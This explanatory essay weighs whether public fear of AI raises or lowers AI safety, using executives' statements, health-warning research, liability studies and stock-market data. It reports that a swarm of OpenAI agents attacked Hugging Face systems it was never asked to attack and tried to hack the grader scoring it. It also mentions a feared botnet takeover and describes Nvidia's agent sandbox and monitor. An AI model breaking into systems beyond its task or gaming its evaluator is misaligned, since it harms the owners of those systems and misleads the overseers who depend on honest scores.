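# Does Fear of AI Risk Make AI Safer or Less Safe?

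## The argument and the chain of causes it assumes

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips that much of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry runs on, argued in January 2026 that fear of AI is making it less safe. He reasoned that frightened people do not invest, and that investment makes the technology safer. Fear, or alarm, here means a widely shared worry that AI will cause grave harm, and it may be larger or smaller than the actual danger. Others in the industry think the opposite, that fear is why companies pay for safety work and governments write rules. Some critics suspect that talk of catastrophe mainly advertises how powerful the products are, or pushes companies and countries into a race.

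### Huang's claim and how it developed

Huang made the remark on No Priors, Elad Gil and Sarah Guo's technology podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models* (2026) dates to 8 January. He complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic and said that it was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. He also asked why people in the industry were seeking rules that would "suffocate startups". He called their intentions "deeply conflicted" because they were chief executives arguing for their own companies, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*. Gizmodo objected that Huang never explained how more money for AI infrastructure makes anyone safer. That is a fair complaint about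 the podcast, and any assessment of his claim has to supply the missing explanation.

By July his emphasis had moved from investors to users. In an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger. This claim is separate from the one about investors. A firm that declines to use AI misses out on its benefits, but whether that makes anyone less safe depends on what the firm does instead.

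Huang made his fullest statements in September. At a G20 event, he urged governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). In a CBS interview that aired on 20 September, he put the chance that the world would end by 2030 at 0%. He said the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and that compromising safety "can't happen". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from Huang's charge against people who were "stirring fear across America", though he added that he did not know their motives.

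Before that interview, Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats his new position as the opposite of the old one. The two are easier to reconcile if speed is the default and loss of control is the exception. Huang and the people he criticises would then disagree about whether the exception applies now.

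Three days later, on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Huang spelled out the exception, saying that labs that cannot control their models should not ship them. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, adds that he backed auditors. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, quotes him as saying that if labs insist that nobody can control their products, then "we have to shut the labs down". When Klein cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, points out that Hinton himself had called such figures a "wild guess". But evidence too thin to support a 10% estimate cannot show that the risk is zero, even for the few years to 2030.

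In the Klein interview, Huang said that Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development into verification, which means checking that a design does what it should. He said AI labs put roughly 80% into capability and 20% into safety evaluation, and that these proportions should gradually flip. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董) reports these figures, and *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) gives the same number for Nvidia. So Huang wants labs to spend a much larger share of their money on safety, but he denies that alarm is a good way to get them to do it.

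### The call to pace development

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, two of the leading frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Pressure to slow down came first from their own staff. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

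Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

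His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not propose a halt. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

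Altman backed the call on 12 September and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. OpenAI now prepares "safety cases", explicit arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly (Constantin, 2026). Altman conceded that shifting focus to safety would have a downside, but thought the shift worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

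Both men restated their positions on 30 November. Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run that day and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people.

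Huang and the two lab heads therefore agree on more than their language suggests. All three want more safety work and accept outside checks, but they differ over where the danger lies. Huang's main remedy, refusing to ship unsafe products, applies at release. Altman complained that the older safety frameworks concentrated on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since it came from agents that OpenAI was still evaluating, and a rule against shipping unsafe products would not have stopped it.

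Each side also has money at stake. Gizmodo reported that Huang's wealth had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began. Fast development sells Nvidia's chips, though Hong observes that a turn towards security would sell chips too. Nvidia has since launched a safety product for AI agents. On the other side, a leading company has an obvious reason to like a rule that holds everyone to the same speed. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion.

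Huang's complaint that the labs are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" also has some basis. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could legally coordinate a slowdown, while Altman said the work could begin without one. These interests are a reason to discount what either side says about its own motives, but they have no bearing on whether fear lowers investment or whether lower investment makes AI more dangerous.

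### From fear to harm, step by step

Huang has not set out his argument in steps. Spelled out, it needs three causal links:

1. Fear of AI lowers investment in AI.
2. Lower investment lowers safety spending, the money and staff that go into finding, preventing or limiting harm from the technology.
3. Lower safety spending makes AI systems less safe.

Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. Alarm may not deter investors, and may even attract them. Gizmodo, otherwise hostile to Huang, argues that companies use society-wide risks as marketing, because a product that could end the world also seems to have unlimited potential. A lab that loses a tenth of its funding may protect its safety team and cut elsewhere. Money for safety also buys little if nobody knows how to solve the problem.

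Fear can also make AI safer in ways that don't depend on total investment. Most directly, it can raise the safety share, the fraction of all investment in the technology that goes to safety. Amodei describes one example of how this could happen. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own firm's good influence, so his account shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how large its effect is.

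Fear can also lead to rules that require companies to spend on safety, however their investors feel. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a system like the US Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing of powerful models and a government power to block unsafe releases. He thought policymakers had grown more open to action as evidence of danger mounted. But fear does not always lead to rules. In September 2026, when the labs' warnings were at their loudest, President Donald Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation. Rules may also discourage investment, as Huang's remark about startups suggests, so they can increase the share of money that goes to safety while reducing the total invested in AI.

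The remaining rival link runs the other way, from fear to danger. Anyone who believes AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic has a reason to fear a rival getting it first, and so to hurry. Amodei rejects a halt partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But a race can start without fear of catastrophe. Trump wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and, in the same month, dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

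### Safety spending as a share of the total

A simple identity separates two effects that Huang's argument runs together. Let *I* be total investment in AI, *s* the safety share and *S* safety spending. Then

*S* = *s* × *I*

This is true by definition. Huang's argument holds *s* fixed, so *S* falls when *I* falls. If fear also raises *s*, whether *S* rises or falls depends on which changes more, *s* or *I*.

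Suppose total investment is $100 billion and 1.0% of it, or $1.0 billion, goes to safety. If fear cuts investment by 10%, to $90 billion, and raises the safety share to 1.2%, safety spending rises by 8%, to $1.08 billion. If the share stayed at 1.0%, safety spending would fall to $0.9 billion. To keep it at $1.0 billion, the share would have to rise to about 1.11%, an increase of roughly 11%. In general, if investment falls by a fraction *f*, the share must rise by a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*) to keep safety spending level.

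| Fall in total investment | Rise in the safety share that keeps safety spending level |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

These are proportional rises, so the last row means a share rising from 1% to 2%. When the share starts small, modest changes in a lab's priorities can outweigh large changes in its funding. Similarly, if labs moved from spending 20% on safety to 80%, as Huang wishes, they could lose three quarters of their funding and still spend as much on safety as before. His ratios are imprecise, and much of what a chip designer calls verification is checking that the product works at all, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

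A race reverses the direction of these effects. If investment rises by 10% while haste cuts the share spent on safety from 1.0% to 0.9%, safety spending falls by 1% and spending on everything else grows by about 10%.

That last case shows why *S* alone cannot settle how safe AI is. Investment also buys computing power, and Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", the regularity by which AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power. More capable systems can do more damage and take more work to make safe. Suppose that the safety work a society needs grows in proportion to *I* raised to some power *k*. The adequacy of its safety spending is then *S* divided by *I*^*k*, which equals *s* × *I*^(1 − *k*). Take a 10% fall in investment with the share unchanged:

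- If *k* = 0, the need is fixed, as it would be for a research result that protects every system once somebody has found it. Adequacy falls by 10%, and Huang is right.
- If *k* = 1, each extra dollar of AI brings its own dose of work. Adequacy does not change, and only the share matters.
- If *k* = 2, danger outruns spending. Adequacy rises by 11%, although safety spending has gone down.

Amodei's worry about AI that speeds up its own development amounts to a belief that *k* is well above 1. Huang has a serious reply. He told Klein that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that evaluation and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend) are part of technical progress. If so, some of the money outside *S* also makes systems safer, and the identity understates how much a fall in investment would reduce safety. Amodei partly agrees. He calls current models a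 "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and expects AI systems to be among the best defences against other AI.

### Safer rides, more injuries

"Safer" can also mean either better unit safety or less total harm. Unit safety is the rate of harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million kilometres ridden on electric scooters. Total harm is the harm from all use of a technology plus the harm from whatever people use in its place.

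Suppose a city's residents travel 40 million kilometres a year on short trips. They ride scooters for 10 million of those kilometres, with 10 injuries per million, and mopeds for the other 30 million, with 8 per million. That makes 340 injuries. Better brakes then halve the scooter rate to 5, and scooters become so popular that they replace mopeds altogether. Injuries fall to 200. If residents had instead travelled the other 30 million kilometres by bus, with 1 injury per million, the same change would have raised injuries from 130 to 200. The scooter injury rate halves in both cases, but total injuries fall in the first and rise in the second.

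Precaution means restricting or delaying a technology until evidence shows it is safe enough. Here the city would keep scooters off the streets until tests showed that the brakes were safe enough. During the ban, the moped riders would suffer 320 injuries a year and the bus passengers 40. Acceleration means developing and deploying a technology faster than would otherwise happen. For example, the city could license the improved scooters a year early, which would bring forward a gain in the moped case and a loss in the bus case.

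Huang's January claim, that investment makes AI safer, is about unit safety. His July claim, that people frightened away from AI come to more harm, is about total harm and holds only if AI replaces something worse. Neither measure is well suited to the danger that most troubles Amodei, because one swarm of agents escaping from a laboratory could do more damage than all the ordinary use of AI in the same year.

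## Whether alarm makes people and firms act or withdraw

Huang's argument begins with the idea that frightened people hold back. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, mostly in public health, where campaigns use frightening messages to persuade people to stop smoking, get vaccinated or go for cancer screening. Economists have studied the related question of what companies do when their products suddenly look dangerous. Most of this research is not about AI, but it bears directly on Huang's starting point and on the rival claim that fear leads to spending on safety.

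### How frightened people respond

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by frightening them. According to an early theory, moderate fear persuades best because badly frightened people stop listening or look for flaws in the message. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which puts more weight on what people believe about the remedy. In this model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Those who believe both things act to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the threat. For example, someone who learns that faulty heaters give off carbon monoxide will buy a detector if detectors seem effective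 and affordable, but may otherwise decide that their own heater is fine.

Fear appeals work on average, but their effect is modest. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants, comparing people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

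Messages worked better when they said the remedy was effective or manageable, and when they described the harm as both severe and personally likely. They also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting habit, and when more of the audience were women.

These results support only part of Witte's model. Reassurance about the remedy strengthened fear appeals, but appeals without it did not backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the older theory about moderate fear, using only studies that compared several levels of fear, and found no sign that very frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear itself, so the findings are better evidence about the effects of frightening messages than about the effects of being frightened.

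Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of reassurance separately across 158 comparisons. Messages telling people that the remedy works had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no difference. Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive effect of 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency towards denial.

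These numbers can't simply be applied to AI, because about 80% of the comparisons concerned health. Fear appeals about the environment or society had an effect of only 0.06. A member of the public who fears AI is in much the same position as one who fears climate change, since neither can get anything like a vaccine and any remedy depends on other people.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the one study that measured vaccination itself found no difference. Averages can also conceal cases where a message backfired. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

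### Warnings about shared dangers

Climate change is a closer comparison. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a comparison group that read a literary passage. A "doom and gloom" message about the effects of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the most of any of the 11. But the people who read it then did less of a tedious number-screening task that paid for planting real trees.

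Effort may have dropped because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people answering an online survey have limited time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, while five other messages, not including the gloomy one, turned out to increase planting. They also raise the possibility that a vast danger makes planting a tree feel futile, which is close to what Witte's model predicts.

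For AI, the findings on policy may matter more than those on trees, because ordinary people can do little about an unsafe model except press companies and governments to act. The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. If warnings about AI work the same way, they will mobilise people who are already worried but put off some of the people campaigners most need to persuade.

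There is less direct evidence on AI warnings. One common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises and questions each one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts people by exposing participants to stories about existential risk. The stories made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

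So worrying about one AI danger does not seem to make a person worry less about another. Regulators and funders, however, have fixed budgets and limited time, and the experiment does not show how they divide them. It also measured concern rather than effort, and the climate results show that the two can differ widely.

### Overdoses from CT scanners

Public alarm usually affects companies through their customers, insurers and lawyers. The most informative case is computed tomography (CT), which combines X-rays from many angles into detailed images of the body. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans because staff had set a scanner wrongly. *The New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. In a 2002 survey,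 3% of patients believed that CT radiation could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a 2010 survey.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used this episode to measure how manufacturers respond to fear. The episode suits this purpose well because the scientific evidence on CT and cancer barely changed over the period, so alarm rose much more than the known danger. They compared eight categories of patents for reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and dose control, with 132 other categories of patents for radiation imaging. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the risk-reducing group, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all radiation imaging equally.

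After 2010, each risk-reducing category gained about 1.8 patents a year relative to the others. By this comparison, each would have had about 1.6 a year without the scare, so patenting roughly doubled (an estimated rise of 110%). That figure would be too high if the scare had also drawn engineers away from other work on radiation imaging. Comparisons with non-radiation diagnostic devices or medical implants gave increases of 56% to 87%. The strictest test, which dropped every company that patented in both the risk-reducing group and the implant group, gave 36%, with weaker statistical support. All the estimates show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

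Applications to the FDA for new radiation diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices, so work on safety did not displace new products. The growth came from applications that mentioned dose.

Some of the new features were simple, such as displays of the dose and alerts when it went too high. Another, iterative reconstruction, was a different way of turning X-ray data into images and could cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce an image slice that the standard method produced in 30 seconds. It was still slower on modern computers, and radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the look of the images. An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that before the scare doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff". Manufacturers already knew about the danger, but their customers' alarm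 made it profitable to address it.

Regulation explains only part of this. The FDA's recommendations and the industry's new standards covered the displays and alerts but not iterative reconstruction. A bill to require scanner operators to be certified never became law.

Fear led customers to use high-radiation procedures less, as Huang would expect, but it also increased the money available for making them safer. Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, the number of these procedures fell by about 20% relative to other imaging. Hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

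The retreat was temporary. Americans had about 62 million CT scans in 2006 and now have an estimated 74 million a year, according to *Dose Exposure vs. Diagnostic Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA also reports that the medical X-ray dose per person fell by 20% over a period starting in 2006. That period began three years before the scare, and RSNA credits a range of efforts to reduce doses, so the overdose story explains only part of the drop. The effect on total harm is harder to judge, because Galasso and Luo measured patents, products and scans rather than cancers, and some of the scans that patients missed would have found treatable disease.

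### Lawsuits and the suppliers who left

Dangerous products also cost companies money through liability, their legal responsibility for injuries their products cause. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of product liability insurance to measure each firm's exposure. Firms with higher insurance costs generally spent more on research and development, but when those costs were very high, further increases were associated with lower spending.

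Their study has two weaknesses here. Research may have raised firms' insurance costs by leading them to launch many untested products, rather than the costs prompting the research. The research they counted was also not specifically about safety. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, from 2017, provides better evidence of cause and effect. It found that when US states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been encouraging innovation.

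In medical implants, by contrast, firms withdrew. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, traced what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 amid widespread problems with its product. Injured patients could no longer recover much from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the raw material. Patients with silicone breast implants brought similar suits against silicone suppliers. In response, suppliers refused to sell to implant makers in general, including those whose devices had caused no trouble.

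Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants excluded. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. A loss of interest among patients is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. The suppliers' own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of their business and they lost little by leaving.

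In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not design or make the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

This is good evidence for Huang's side. The companies threatened with lawsuits could do little to make implants safer and had little reason to stay in the market. Galasso and Luo warn that something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where large suppliers serve many small start-ups that a big claim would bankrupt. Nvidia is unlikely to leave, since AI is the core of its business. An insurer or a cloud-computing company that earns little from AI start-ups would find it much easier to leave.

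Lawsuits can also slow the release of products without stopping the research behind them. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found that among leading medical device firms, both the companies being sued and their rivals introduced fewer new products in the affected categories. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

### Does moderate fear work best?

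It is tempting to fit all this to a hump-shaped curve, on which moderate fear encourages safety innovation and extreme fear drives companies out. The logic is simple. The return on a new safety feature depends on how much extra customers will pay for it and how many of them still want the product. Fear raises the first and may lower the second. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to develop a safer scanner:

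| Level of fear | Extra that each buyer pays for safety | Scanners sold | Return on the safety feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10,000 | 100 | $1.0 million |
| Moderate | $20,000 | 80 | $1.6 million |
| Extreme | $30,000 | 20 | $0.6 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a hump is plausible for companies even though psychologists found no such pattern in individuals, who have no sales to lose.

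Viscusi and Moore's result is hump-shaped. The CT and implant studies seem to fit the same pattern, with CT on the rising side and implants on the falling side, but only if alarm was greater in the implant case, and nobody measured it on a common scale. Other differences between the cases could also explain the result. CT manufacturers faced worried customers and already had a remedy available, whereas polymer suppliers faced lawsuits over implants they did not design. When Tannenbaum and colleagues tested for a hump in individuals, they required at least three levels of fear within the same study, because one researcher's "moderate" may be another's "low". The CT and implant studies don't meet that standard, since each compares conditions before and after a single shock. Researchers could also look for the falling side in gene therapy after a patient's death and in nuclear patents after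 reactor accidents.

In the CT study, Galasso and Luo offer a different explanation, in which the effect of fear on innovation depends on how much safer companies can make their products. In their model, fear makes safer products more profitable and riskier ones less so. If existing products are much less safe than science allows, companies can make many improvements, and total innovation is likely to rise. If products are already about as safe as anyone knows how to make them, the lower profits from riskier products outweigh the gains from safer ones, and innovation falls. Individuals' responses also depend on what they believe can be done, since Bigsby and Albarracín found that frightening messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective.

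This account fits the evidence better than a simple hump. It implies that alarm about AI should be most productive where engineers already know roughly what to build, such as tools that restrict what an AI agent can reach. Alarm should do less for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as making sure that a system much more capable than people keeps to the goals they give it. More money for those problems would first have to go toward finding a remedy, and customers have little reason to fund research that may never find one.

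### The Hugging Face breach and Nvidia's safety platform

The AI industry had its own scare in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. On 28 September Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, designed to stop AI agents from exceeding the authority people have given them.

Hong describes two main parts of the platform. OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments that limit their access to files, tools, networks and passwords. Sentry runs outside those environments on Nvidia's own data-processing chips and monitors the agents. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, said the platform "could have stopped the breach" if frontier labs had used it early on when evaluating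 their models.

At first sight, this resembles the CT story. A frightening incident exposed a weakness, and within weeks Nvidia was selling a remedy and citing the incident as the reason customers needed it. Its chief executive is also the one who complains most loudly about fear. After the CT scare, the biggest manufacturers were the quickest to adopt iterative reconstruction and seem to have gained market share. Nvidia can likewise sell more chips to customers who want Sentry.

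But the timing does not show that the breach caused the investment. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 1 June that Microsoft was working with OpenShell and that the software companies Canonical and Red Hat were building it into their products, so at least that part of the platform existed well before September. Nvidia might have released the rest anyway, since businesses that let agents handle their files and passwords have good reason to want controls even if they don't know about the breach. Boitano's claim about what would have happened is also a seller's judgement, qualified by "from what we know".

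The case shows that alarm about AI and investment in AI safety can rise together, so fear does not always drive such investment away. It cannot show how often that happens, or whether other companies quietly dropped their plans for AI agents after the breach. A proper test would, like the CT study, compare new products and patents for controlling agents with those for other agent features, before and after the breach. It would also need to count the companies that stopped using agents, because their withdrawal would not show up in patent data.

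## Whether fear has moved investment in AI

Fear of AI and spending on it have grown together in the United States. When the Pew Research Center first polled Americans on the subject in 2021, those more concerned than excited outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one (52% against 9%), according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, which may explain a little of the change. But Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and in all five more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

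Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, rose just as sharply over the last part of that period. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports plans for 2026 that add up to as much as $740 billion, about 80% more. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

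At first sight these figures refute Huang's claim that fear drives investors away. But investment might have grown even faster if people had been calmer. More capable AI attracts money and also frightens people, so progress in AI could push both trends up while fear holds investment back. Suppose that a year's progress would add *b* to investment if nobody were afraid. It also adds *a* points of fear, and each point of fear costs *d* in investment. Investment then changes by

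*b* − *a* × *d*

If *b* is $400 billion, *a* is 10 points and *d* is $7 billion, investment rises by $330 billion, about what the four companies' plans imply, even though fear reduces it by $70 billion. The growth in spending shows that *b* is larger than *a* × *d*, but not whether *d* is zero.

Measuring *d* requires a change in fear caused by something other than progress in AI. No episode in AI has isolated the effect of fear as well as the CT scare did, but in September 2026 the heads of the leading labs frightened investors over a single weekend, and in November people in dozens of places voted directly on data centres.

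### What Americans are afraid of

IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Warns AI 'End‑of‑World' Talk Is Scaring Investors and Slowing Safety* reports that Huang blamed talk of "the end of the world" in particular. People have many other reasons to dislike AI.

Fear of extinction is common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

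Yet when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March. The September warnings therefore seem to have barely changed how Americans expect AI to affect them personally.

People worry about AI's effect on jobs about as much as they worry about losing control of it. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In *Most Americans think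 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), one respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, says he can picture driverless trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that concern about the environment and education is growing among young adults.

Fear of AI has not stopped people from using it. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about AI's future, a pattern that the polling company Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This pattern counts against Huang's July claim that alarm scares workers and companies away from AI, but does not disprove it. Wealth may raise both use and worry, and worried people might use AI even more if they were calmer.

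The public does not set the budgets of four technology companies, so its fear can affect them only through customers, shareholders or politics. Politics looks like the most likely route, because 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred a slowdown.

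### Share prices after the September warnings

Amodei's call to slow down came out on Saturday 12 September, and American markets next opened on Monday. The table's closing figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) for the indexes and sectors, and from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) for the chipmakers. Its prices for the big buyers of chips are from Monday morning and come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

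| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −0.48% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.67% |
| Communication companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Micron and Sandisk | about −5% |
| Alphabet (morning) | almost +2% |
| Microsoft (morning) | +1.6% |
| Meta (morning) | about +1.4% |
| Amazon (morning) | about −1.6% |

Economists use event studies to judge whether news moved a share price. They estimate how far the share would have moved with the rest of the market that day and attribute the remainder to the news. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as far as the market (an assumed figure), they would have fallen by about 1.0% without the news, which leaves about 2.3% for the news. A chipmaker's shares can easily move that much on a day without major news, so a single fall is weak evidence that the news caused it. A proper study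 would average over many warnings and incidents.

Oil prices and expected interest rates could also have depressed technology shares that day. Xinhua reports that oil had risen above $105 a barrel and that traders saw an 88% chance of an interest rate rise that week. But neither easily explains why the sellers of AI chips fell while three of their biggest customers rose. Alphabet and Meta both belong to the communication sector, which finished the day well up, so their gains probably lasted beyond the morning.

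Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg this explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, the big technology companies must keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with more cash. Nvidia would lose in that case because its revenue comes from its customers' spending on data centres.

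On this reading, investors expected the labs' warnings to reduce investment in AI, which gives Huang some support. But they were reacting to a proposed slowdown that was meant to reduce spending on capabilities, whereas Huang had described frightened investors withholding money that would have made AI safer. A fall in Nvidia's share price does not directly cut any lab's safety budget, though it may indirectly reduce funding for safety research, since some grants depend on the value of AI companies.

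The small size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because investors might have thought a slowdown unlikely but very costly to Nvidia. For example, if the weekend's news raised the chance of a slowdown by 5 percentage points, and a slowdown would cost Nvidia 46% of its value, the shares should fall by 2.3%. Luria himself doubted that the labs were slowing down, because none had announced a halt to training. The analyst Dan Ives thought that Meta and other rivals would use any pause to catch up. The Chinese lab Z.AI raised another $5 billion that weekend.

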